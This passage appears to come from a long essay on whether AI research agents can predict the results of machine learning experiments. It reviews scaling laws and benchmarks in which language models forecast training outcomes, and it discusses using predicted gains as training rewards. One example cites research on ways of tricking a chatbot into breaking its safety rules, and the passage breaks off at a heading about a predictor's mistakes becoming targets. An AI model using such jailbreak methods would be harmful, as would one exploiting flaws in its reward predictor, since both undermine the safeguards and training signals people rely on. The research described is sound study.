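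Random search, which makes no use of predictions, lowered the loss to 0.9873. An older method called TPE lowered it to 0.9768, nearly four times the improvement in the same computing time. TPE sorts past trials into better and worse, then tries settings that look more like the better ones, so it builds a simple predictive model from scratch during the search. The agent that could rewrite the code, using Claude Opus 4.6, effectively tied with TPE at 0.9770.

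The failures show how much each method relied on prediction. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials, TPE in 11% and the Opus agent in 5%. Opus was evidently quite good at judging which changes would fit on the chip, so language models already have some ability to predict this. Two methods built on a smaller language model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, although they were given the results of every earlier trial. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models of that size are bad at keeping track of what they have learned during a search. Their best result, 0.9739, combined an older method that kept track of the search with Opus, which changed the older method's suggestions on about 30% of trials. These models are now out of date, so the ranking may be too. But TPE's lead over random search suggests that prediction helps even when a run lasts five minutes.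 Access to past results isn't enough by itself, since some of the language-model methods had all of them and still did worse than random search.

Karpathy rejects the comparison with tuning because his agent can write any code. But in a Hacker News discussion he admitted that without more specific instructions it tends to do something like tuning. When he told it to look for inspiration in a related public project, it also tried new network designs, some of which helped. Training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent found these improvements after Karpathy chose where it should look, a choice Sourbut would attribute to taste.

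### When the test is smaller than the real run

Companies can't run 700 experiments at full size, so they test ideas on small models. Karpathy expects groups of agents to tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with people contributing if they want to. Testing ideas on small models first is a good reply to the objection, and it is already standard practice.

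A small test is also a predictor, so the same formula applies. If the gains on a small model have a correlation of 0.75 with the gains on a large one, then testing all sixteen ideas on the small model and running the winner on the large one gains 1.32 on average. If a small run takes a hundredth of the compute of a large one, the whole procedure takes only as much compute as 1.16 large runs. But nobody knows the correlation in advance, and it probably falls as the gap in size grows. Karpathy's larger model was only twice as deep as the one his agent had tuned.

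Short runs can mislead even when the size stays the same. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a change might speed up the first five minutes of training and then stop the model from improving further. Another replied that you can fit a curve to the start of each run, estimate where it is heading and give the promising ones more time, which would help but still relies on prediction.

Some methods barely work on small models. A researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He thought it might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, an agent that relied on a test on GPT-2 would have rejected one of the methods that made chatbots useful.

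METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raises the same problem in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speed-up of about 31 times. Fairly simple changes, such as tuning settings or switching to a new software library, accounted for about 21 of the 31, which favours trying many easy ideas at low cost. But METR also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains in AI have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Small tests tend to understate the value of such innovations.

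Experiments on small models can find ideas that also work on large ones. Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest's record includes only winning entries, so it doesn't show how many ideas failed on small models but would have worked on large ones.

### Scaling laws

A more careful approach is to run each method at several sizes and extend the trend. A *scaling law* is a formula for that trend. A common form is

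loss = floor + k × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing power, the floor is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, and *k* and *b* are numbers that the researcher fits to the runs she has already done. A larger *b* means that the method improves faster as C grows.

As an invented example, suppose two methods both have a floor of 2. Method A has *k* = 1.00 and *b* = 0.10, and method B has *k* = 1.10 and *b* = 0.12. We measure computing power in multiples of the smallest run.

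| Computing power | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | A |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.834 | A |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.633 | A, barely |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.364 | B |

A researcher who can only do runs up to size 100 will see A beat B every time. If she keeps the winner, she will use A for the big run and get the worse model. If she instead fits a curve to each method's results, she will see that B is catching up and should overtake A soon after size 100, which none of her results shows directly.

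A scaling law is therefore a world model, though a very narrow one. The state is a training setup, the action is to multiply the computing power, and the prediction is the new loss. Researchers who propose using scaling laws instead of intuition are replacing a model in someone's head with one they can write down, so they agree with Liu that the work needs a predictive model. But their proposal also helps to defend premise 5, because an agent that can fit the curve with a few lines of code doesn't need an instinct for how loss falls with size. Tenenbaum's language model similarly wrote a physics simulation instead of guessing whether the blocks would fall.

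The researcher still has to judge which ideas deserve a curve, because each curve takes several runs. A law fitted to one method doesn't predict how a different, untested method will perform. It also usually predicts the loss, and she may care more about whether the model can solve mathematics problems. Small errors also matter. If B's true *b* is 0.11 instead of 0.12, its lead at size 10,000 becomes a tie. And for something like human feedback on GPT-2, the curve might be flat at every size she could run, with no sign that it would bend at larger ones.

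These predictions matter most at the largest scale, where Liu says that often "you only run once". If the curves suggest that method B will do better but an experienced researcher expects A to, the company can't train both to check. It picks one, waits for weeks, and learns how that method did but not how the other would have done.

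## How well language models predict experiments compared with human researchers

Researchers can test this kind of forecasting by describing an experiment to a person or a language model and asking for a prediction of the result. It is hard to find experiments that the model hasn't read about, so the tests use recent papers, unpublished work, or experiments that the researchers ran themselves.

### Pairs of ideas

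In mid-2025, ordinary language models did badly at predicting which of two research ideas would work better, and so did the researchers who tried it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested them with pairs of ideas for reaching the same research goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The models and researchers had to predict which idea would do better on most of a set of at least three benchmarks, so guessing would score 50%. The ideas and results came from conference papers. In each of the 1,585 test questions, at least one idea had appeared after June 1, 2024, when the training text of the study's main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

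For the human comparison, 25 specialists in natural language processing answered 45 of the questions. Five people with the relevant background answered each question, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 questions, or 48.9%. Counting only the best performer in each of the five topics raises that to 60%, but this overstates human accuracy because nobody could have picked those people in advance. The majority votes also reflected little consensus. Each expert agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

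GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the test, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers, and OpenAI's o3 did about the same. Each model saw every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the correct idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so 51.9% may reflect a little knowledge.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and their outcomes. With the paper search, it reached 77% on the full test. On the 45 questions the experts had answered, which were harder than average, it got 29 right (64.4%), seven more than the experts' vote. But with so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

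Published papers usually report that the new method won, so a system could do well by always picking the newer idea. But when the researchers split the questions by whether the newer idea had won, the system's accuracy hardly changed. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas, half from people and half from an AI agent. Other researchers had already carried these out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Leaving out ties, the system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly, or 63.6%. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new work.

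By January 2026, models without special training did somewhat better than chance on a related task. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used complete programs that AI agents had written for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past machine learning competitions. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. When a model had to rank a longer list, its first choice was the true best only 31% of the time, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the true order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

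### Three recipes for training a network

Ziming Liu helped build a test of the intuition he calls "vibe training". *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions, each describing a small artificial dataset, such as points along two interleaved spirals, and three recipes for training a network on it. The test-taker sees the code for both and has to predict which recipe will give the smallest error on new data. Because the researchers generated the data themselves, a model can't have read the answer in a paper.

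The researchers ran every recipe ten times from different random starts. They kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of both rivals, so test-takers can't attribute a wrong answer to random variation between runs. But the rule also removed close comparisons, which working researchers often face.

In about a third of the questions, the recipes differ only in the network's architecture, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. In another third, they differ only in the optimizer and its settings. In the rest, they differ in both. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

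| Test-taker | All questions | Architecture only | Optimizer only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 | 58 | 87 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76 | 61 | 86 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72 | 48 | 87 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 38 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 70 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 49 | 51 | 37 |
| Best of ten researchers, on 50 questions | 66 | 64 | 75 | 58 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

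The result of an optimizer comparison can often be predicted from how far the weights can move before training ends, so a recipe with a tiny learning rate will probably lose. No single quantity is enough to predict an architecture comparison, because the effects of width, depth and connections depend on one another and on the task.

Recent models have improved much more on optimizer questions than on architecture questions. Llama 3.1, from 2024, got 49% of the architecture questions right, while GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable in general, got 38%, only a little better than guessing.

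### Correcting for guesses

A score of 76% on three-way questions includes some lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues estimate how many with a simple formula. Suppose the test-taker knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses on the rest. With *k* choices,

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

For the best models, accuracy is 0.76 and *k* is 3, so

0.76 = a + (1 − a)/3

a = (0.76 − 1/3) × 3/2 = 0.64

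The models score as if they can identify the right answer to 64% of the questions and pick at random on the other 36%. A formula based on this assumption gives a score of 82% with two choices and about 68% with ten. The researchers tested four models with two, three, five and ten choices, and the formula fitted all four models' scores well.

It also gives a rough way to compare tests with different numbers of choices. The specially trained GPT-4.1 scored 77% on pairs of ideas, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.54. DeepSeek scored 61.5% on pairs of programs, which corresponds to 0.23, and GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on architecture, which corresponds to only 0.07. These figures correct only for guessing, not for differences in how hard the questions are.

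The formula can't be right in general, because people and models can have partial information about the answer to a question. It also implies that picking the best of a thousand recipes is barely harder than picking the best of ten. That is believable only if one recipe always stands out, as the filter in *ArchitectureIQ* ensures.

### How good the human researchers were

Ten machine learning researchers each answered the same 50 questions from the benchmark. They averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%, so the leading models seem to do better.

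A score on 50 questions is imprecise. Someone who gets 66% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 78%. The best researcher answered only 22 architecture questions and got 14 right. That is 64% (the paper's text gives 65%), and their true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 80%. This isn't enough to show that the best human is better at architecture than Claude Opus 5, which scored 61% on 170 questions.

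Luck also inflates the highest of ten scores. If all ten researchers had a true accuracy of exactly 51%, their top score would be about 62% on average. Their average score is therefore a better guide to human skill than the top score, and the best models beat that average by 25 points.

Pooling the opinions of several experts may not improve predictions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested experts on a related task, predicting which of two versions of a web page would do better with real visitors. Individual experts were right 48.5% of the time, and the majority vote of fifteen was right on 24 of 50 pages. The experts agreed so strongly that the fifteen were statistically equivalent to fewer than two independent experts. Their confident answers were no more accurate than their other answers.

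These results count against the claim that good experimenters know roughly what an experiment will show before they run it. If researchers do useful work while predicting this badly, perhaps an AI system can too. But none of the tests measured people on their own projects. The experts in these studies judged a stranger's idea in a few minutes, while the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story was judging proposals at his own company. A researcher could be good at judging proposals at work and still do poorly on these tests.

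### When only the data change

Which recipe works best depends on the data. To test whether models account for this, Ren and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that had the same three recipes but different datasets. In one pair, the data are sequences of symbols in which each symbol makes some next symbols more likely than others. Increasing these differences in likelihood changed which network design performed best.

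Four models answered 46% to 50% of the questions correctly in 52 pairs where the winning recipe changed between datasets. A test-taker that ignored the dataset would give the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it could not score above 50%. The models nearly did this, changing their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs. They scored 81% to 95% where the same recipe won on both datasets.

A second set of 25 pairs shows this pattern even more clearly. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe for both datasets in every pair. GPT-6 Astra got both halves right in 3 of the 25 pairs (12%), compared with 11% expected from random guessing. Such pairs are rare enough that the researchers had to search for them, so ignoring the data lowers a model's score on the main benchmark only slightly. It could hurt predictions much more in research where the intervention is a change to the training data.

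Reasoning for longer didn't help the models much. On a fixed set of 50 questions, their scores stayed within the margin of error, and they rarely changed their answers. When the models were first given ten solved examples, Opus 5 still scored 70%, and three other models' scores rose or fell by two to four points. Ren and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to alchemy, a collection of tricks without a theory to reason from.

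Some of this predictive skill can still be put into words. Opus 5 answered new questions and wrote down general rules as it went. One rule was that in a short run, the optimizer that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable tends to do best. Each rule gained or lost credit according to the real results, and another model merged the duplicates. Giving GPT-4o 20 of these rules raised its score on a 50-question test from 53.2% to 67.6%. The rules hardly helped Opus 5 itself, presumably because it already knew most of what it had written.

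The list of rules is a small counterexample to Liu's claim that the field lacks a language for such knowledge, although most of its successful rules concern optimizers, where the models were already strong. A simple statistical formula that takes 87 numbers about each question also scored 74.2%, after training on questions of the same kind. Fairly simple methods can therefore come close to 76% on *ArchitectureIQ*, so that score is weak evidence that a model can foresee what happens in a large training run.

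### Predicting the size of a change

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model can tell a small improvement from a large one. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the score a solution would get after a change. They started with a middling solution to each of eight MLE-bench tasks. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and carried out 288 changes to these solutions. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, but every change had to be one that a competent person might suggest in good faith.

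Five models then predicted the result of each change from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact edit. Removing failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes. The researchers measured each change in standard deviations of the results on the same task, so that tasks scored in different units, such as dollars of error on a taxi fare, could go on one graph.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
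|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, and its square root is the correlation *r* from the example with sixteen ideas and money for one run. Opus 5.5 has an *r* of 0.70, so running the idea it rates highest would gain 0.70 × 1.77 = 1.24 on average, nearly as much as running six randomly chosen ideas and keeping the best (1.27). Kimi K3's *r* of 0.36 gives a gain of 0.64, less than the best of three randomly chosen ideas (0.85).

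Those figures probably overstate how accurate predictions would be in ordinary research. Half of the changes were meant to make results worse, so good and bad ideas were easier to tell apart than when every idea is a serious attempt at improvement. On the other hand, each change was run only once, so chance variation in the results would have kept even a perfect forecaster below an R² of 1.

The slope shows how large the predictions were compared with the results. When a change raised the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. That is true, but a forecaster who is unsure ought to make predictions that vary less than the results do. An agent choosing what to run needs the opposite comparison, from the prediction to the result. The slope in that direction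 is

R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1, the actual gain averages about 0.8. For Kimi K3, it averages 0.62. By this measure, Opus 5.5's forecasts are slightly too extreme, and Kimi K3's are more so.

Models' forecasts didn't favour their own ideas. They were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' forecasts for the same ideas, a difference that could easily be chance. Models still misjudged many of the changes they proposed. When the researchers asked for ideas that would raise the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

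Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. An agent that had measured its accuracy on one project would therefore have little idea how far to trust its predictions on the next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that records of earlier experiments can make such predictions much better, but Bansal and colleagues wanted to know how well a model predicts results on a task that is new to it.

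More reasoning helped the strongest models here, unlike in *ArchitectureIQ*. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. This may be because a complete program gives a model more to work through than a short recipe does. *ArchitectureIQ* may also have missed a modest benefit, since a test of 50 questions can't detect a difference of less than about seven points.

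Unreliable forecasts can still help decide which experiments to run. Researchers at Meta found that language models were poor at predicting exact results, so they had a model rank fifteen candidate programs and ran only the top-ranked one. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised their agent's average score on 20 research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. Running all fifteen every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the ranking achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain.

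### Choosing experiments over a whole project

In October 2026, the best language model beat human experts at running a series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, recruited 24 experts for eight research tasks, with at least two on each task. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each project could use up to 40 hours on one chip. The best human attempt at each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score. The uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks and results varied a lot between them.

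The experts were better at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately by giving models 1,173 experiments from these projects, along with earlier results from the same project, and asking them to predict the next score. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, measured against the typical change from one experiment to the next. Chance differences between runs keep the error from falling below about 0.211. The best models had closed half of the gap between these two errors, and at the current rate they will have closed 90% of it around October 2030.

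So a model can choose experiments better than experts even when its forecasts contain plenty of avoidable error. One explanation is that an agent with 40 hours of computing can recover from a bad guess, since it sees each result before it picks the next experiment. Choosing well also takes ideas and careful reading of results. These tasks were small and had quick, reliable scores, so they are weak evidence about how well an agent would choose a month-long run that it can start only once.

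An earlier benchmark, TastyBench, was meant to measure research taste by having models guess which of 38 reinforcement learning papers had gained citations fastest. The leading models of late 2025 all did poorly. But papers gain citations for many reasons besides how well their methods work, and no humans took the test, so the results don't show whether the models had worse taste than people.

### What the errors have in common

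Models tend to know general rules about methods but neglect the data those methods will be applied to. *ArchitectureIQ* shows this most directly, but Zheng and colleagues found something similar with real programs. Adding raw rows of data to the code barely improved the model's choices, whereas adding a written report on the data raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. A typical report might include the fact that only 8.5% of the examples belonged to one of the two classes. A report about the wrong task made no difference, so the model was using the report's content. In the study of 288 ideas, providing a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5.

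People, like the models, can be right about a method in general but wrong about where it will work. Liu's friend made this mistake when he expected his computer vision trick to help a language model.

The data in *ArchitectureIQ* are random symbols, formulas and points on curves, so ignorance of the physical world can't explain the models' errors. Knowing how a cup falls wouldn't help anyone see that a change in the symbols favours a different network. These errors support the weak conclusion of the digital argument, that AI research doesn't need physical knowledge, but count against premise 5, that language models have every other predictive ability the research needs.

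Some tasks in the study of 288 ideas depend on facts about the world. In a task to predict New York taxi fares, adding each trip's distance from the airports raised the score by 0.43 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 0.18 and Kimi K3 a rise of 0.36. A model can learn from text where taxis go. Another task was to predict which requests for a free pizza had succeeded, and the idea was to include whether the giver's name was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96, close to the true gain of 2.75, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. Kimi K3 has presumably learned that a free pizza needs a giver, so it probably failed to infer why that mattered.

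The best hint that Opus 5.5 lacks knowledge of the physical world is that it predicted results worst on the two tasks that used images, identifying dog breeds and cleaning up scanned documents. But its large error on the dog-breed task was about the effect of a training setting. More knowledge of dogs wouldn't have corrected it, though seeing more training runs might have. GPT-6 Astra had proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in the first stage of training. Opus 5.5 expected this to lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it raised the score by 1.00.

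Physical experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts even for physical experiments. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked human experts and language models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts got about 20% right, and models from around the start of 2026 got between 14% and 26%. The experts were clearly better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. In the machine learning test by Zheng and colleagues, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident. The models in *SciPredict* might have lacked this pattern because they have no laboratory experience, but the two studies also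 used different models and different kinds of question, which could explain the difference.

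## Whether language models learn to predict from past experiments

In most of those tests, the model had to forecast a result without seeing earlier experiments from the same project, which researchers rarely have to do. The senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story presumably had years of results to draw on when he told the intern not to bother. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, from Amazon and four universities, tested how much a language model's predictions improve when it reads the lab notebook first.

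### Predicting the gain

Their research world model takes a research environment (*E*), an intervention (*a*) and a history of past experiments (*H*), and predicts the *gain*, which is the improvement over the unchanged starting setup. In the learning rate example, the environment is the small language model with its data, its budget and its starting rate of 0.02, which gave a loss of 1.000. Doubling the rate is an intervention with a gain of 1.000 − 0.990 = 0.010. Doubling it again has a gain of 1.000 − 1.030 = −0.030. Those two results are the history, and the researcher might next want to predict the gain from a rate that rises gradually.

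Identical runs can give different results, so an intervention doesn't have one true gain. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for the median, the value that half of all possible runs would exceed:

predicted gain = M(*E*, *a*, *H*) ≈ median of *g* over runs of *a* in *E*

Here M is the model and *g* is the gain measured in a single run. If five runs with the gradual rate gained −0.002, 0.006, 0.011, 0.013 and 0.040, the median would be 0.011, no matter how much luck raised the highest gain.

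M is an ordinary language model, usually Claude Opus 5, that can't run code or search the web. The researchers put the history into its prompt, including what each experiment changed and what it gained. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns from its prompt while its weights stay the same.

The history comes from 2,653 real experiments in nine environments, which took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips:

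171,862 / 2,653 ≈ 65 GPU-hours per experiment

At $3 an hour, an experiment costs about $194 on average, and all of them together cost a little over half a million dollars. The average time ranges from 16 hours for changes to how a finished model runs to about 407 hours for reinforcement learning on a model with seven billion weights. Six of the environments involve pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. All six use models with fewer than 300 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

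### Records from the same environment

In five environments, the researchers gave Opus 5 some of the records and asked it to predict the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and real gains. For comparison, the researchers also applied a nearest-neighbour method to the same records, which predicts the median gain of the past interventions whose descriptions are most like the new one.

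| Environment | Records given | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining OLMo3-100M, a small text model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model, which fills in blanks instead of writing left to right | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Improving Qwen3-1.7B at mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Improving OLMo-3-7B at coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
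| Making a Gemma 4 model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Nearest neighbours did slightly better on average than Opus 5 without records, so part of the benefit of records requires no understanding of machine learning. But Opus 5 predicted better than nearest neighbours from the same records in every environment. In the coding environment, it improved with only 34 records.

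We can roughly treat these rank correlations as the *r* in the example with sixteen ideas and money for one run. The expected gain from Opus 5's choice then rises from 0.90 without records to 1.36 with them. The first figure is slightly more than the expected gain from running three random ideas and keeping the best, and the second is about the same as the gain from running seven.

Wang and colleagues tested selection directly by repeatedly drawing sixteen interventions and having each method pick three. They then measured the gain lost by missing the best candidate:

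loss = best gain among the sixteen − best gain among the three

Records reduced this loss by an average of 58% across the five environments. For OLMo3-100M, the loss was 0.0132 bits per byte with random picks, 0.0028 when Opus 5 picked without records, and 0.0007 when it picked with them.

The difference between 0.0028 and 0.0007 would be hard to notice in a single project, because scores from three training runs of the unchanged OLMo3-100M model had a standard deviation of 0.0054. Each record also comes from a single run, so the best score among sixteen interventions is partly due to luck, which no predictor can foresee. Better ranking overall doesn't guarantee better picks. In the Gemma environment, Opus 5 with records ranked the interventions best, but nearest neighbours lost less when choosing three.

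### Records from other environments

A new project has no records of its own. To imitate this, the researchers predicted 71 interventions in each of five pretraining environments, using only 244 records from the other four. They removed any record of the same intervention or a close copy.

| Environment to predict | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
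| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The loss from missing the best candidate fell by 52%. The improvement in ranking was smaller than with records from the same environment, and for OLMo3-190M and Marin it could be due to chance. The two OLMo3 environments also use different sizes of the same design, so records from one should be unusually informative about the other. But the largest improvement was on Nanochat, a small version of Karpathy's public model, whose design no other environment shares.

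Nearest neighbours did worse than no records in all five environments, and the optimizer Muon shows why. Nanochat's starting setup already uses Muon, and one of the test interventions replaced it with a variant. Most of the similar changes in the other environments had helped, so nearest neighbours predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, but the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Changing to Muon can be a big improvement for a project with an older optimizer, but Nanochat already had that improvement and could only lose it. Nearest neighbours misses this difference because it compares descriptions of changes, and these descriptions look alike. With no records, Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035, presumably because it read the starting setup and knew something about Muon.

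Marin had the weakest results. Its rank correlation rose only from 0.42 to 0.50, and the loss from picking three of sixteen went up slightly, from 0.00074 to 0.00079. Even without records, Opus 5 had avoided 93% of the loss from random picks, so there was little left to remove. The low rank correlation is harder to explain, but experience from elsewhere may not apply well to Marin's recipe. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from related environments. Changing how the learning rate falls late in training improved all 15 runs on OLMo-3 models and three of four on Qwen3, but only one of eight on Marin, where the rate already falls to zero.

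### Several rounds of research

Researchers learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, so Wang and colleagues also ran five trials of eight rounds each on OLMo3-100M. Each round added 16 new interventions, and the model picked three from all those still available. The results were then added to its history, so even a model that started with no records had some after the first round. Starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, while starting with 244 from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

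The result with records from other environments is more useful in practice, because a company that trains models already has the results of its earlier projects, while running 244 experiments just to choose 24 better ones would make little sense. The trials also replayed experiments that the researchers had already run, so they tested how well the model chooses among ideas but not whether it can come up with them.

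### Records compared with stronger models

Records of past experiments improved predictions more than using a better model did. Across 13 language models tested on OLMo3-100M, rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. The weakest model with records, Mistral-Large-3, did slightly better than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

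The choice of model still matters. Mistral-Large-3 did worse than nearest neighbours, which scored 0.78 with the same records by copying the results of similar experiments.

Once the records exist, asking Opus 5 for predictions about sixteen interventions costs about $6.30, around 5% of the cost of a typical experiment in the collection.

### Learning from half a million programs

Larger models also didn't help much when Zheng and colleagues had them compare pairs of competition programs. Among Qwen models with between 4 billion and about a trillion weights, accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 billion. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy of 61.5% is more useful than it sounds, because running both programs and comparing their scores on held-back training data identified the better one only 72.2% of the time. The prediction therefore provided about half of the advantage that running the programs has over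 tossing a coin:

(61.5 − 50) / (72.2 − 50) ≈ 0.52

Zheng and colleagues used these predictions in an agent called ForeAgent. It writes ten candidate improvements, compares them in pairs, and runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best results in about a sixth of the time an ordinary agent needed. Its final results were also 6% better, measured by the share of human competitors it beat.

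Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, put the experience into a model's weights instead of its prompt. They trained a small model (four billion weights) on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 tasks from the same benchmark. It learned to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, progress reports and the final score. On 1,700 new programs for those tasks, its prediction matched the real output in substance 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training.

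Some of that advantage comes from knowing what scores are normal for each task. The trained model's predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of programs, but guessing from past scores on the same task achieved 55.2%. On three tasks that weren't in its training, the model matched the real output only 53.3% of the time, although the best larger model did worse, at 42.1%. Much of the skill is also closer to debugging than to forecasting how well a network will learn. More than half of the training programs crashed, and the model predicted every syntax error, which can be found by reading the code carefully. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

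The predictions were still good enough to help an agent. On average, the agent's solutions reached the 45th percentile of human competitors without the predictions, and between the 47th and the 52nd when it used them to choose or revise programs, depending on the method. When the agent ran a program only if the prediction was uncertain or indicated a new best score, it spent 30% to 40% less time on real runs and got similar results.

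### Training a model on predicted results

A research world model can also teach another model to have better ideas. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of thousands of attempts, which is a problem when every attempt is a training run. Lin and colleagues estimate that a modest amount of such training would involve 25,600 proposals. At 45 GPU-hours each, testing them would take

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

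and cost over $16 million. They had GPT-6 Sol predict the gains instead, with 100 real records in its prompt, and rewarded a 27-billion-weight Qwen model for proposals with high predicted gains. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predictions and added the results to the records, for a total of 200 real runs.

The Qwen model was then tested by running its proposals on ten tasks it hadn't trained on. On ordinary text models, its average proposal worsened the result by 0.0079 bits per byte before this training and improved it by 0.0171 afterwards. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals improved the result by 0.0062 on average, even with 300 records. Collecting those 300 records cost $60,000. The smaller set of records and the predictions cost $40,100, or $56,100 including the reinforcement learning.

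The trained model was far from reliable, as about 39% of its proposals for text models still made them worse. Much of the average gain came from Qwen3 models, and its proposals for Nanochat were slightly harmful on average. But the predictions did account for what each project already used. GPT-6 Sol favoured a Muon-type optimizer for OLMo-3 and Qwen3 and rejected it for Nanochat. In real runs, 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used this optimizer and all of the Qwen3 ones led to improvements, while it made Nanochat worse by 0.044 on average.

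Records helped GPT-6 Sol much less with proposing ideas than with judging them, so a model can apparently get better at judging ideas without proposing better ones. On text models, its proposals gained 0.0065 on average with no records, lost 0.0020 with 100, and gained 0.0062 with 300.

### When the predictor's mistakes become targets

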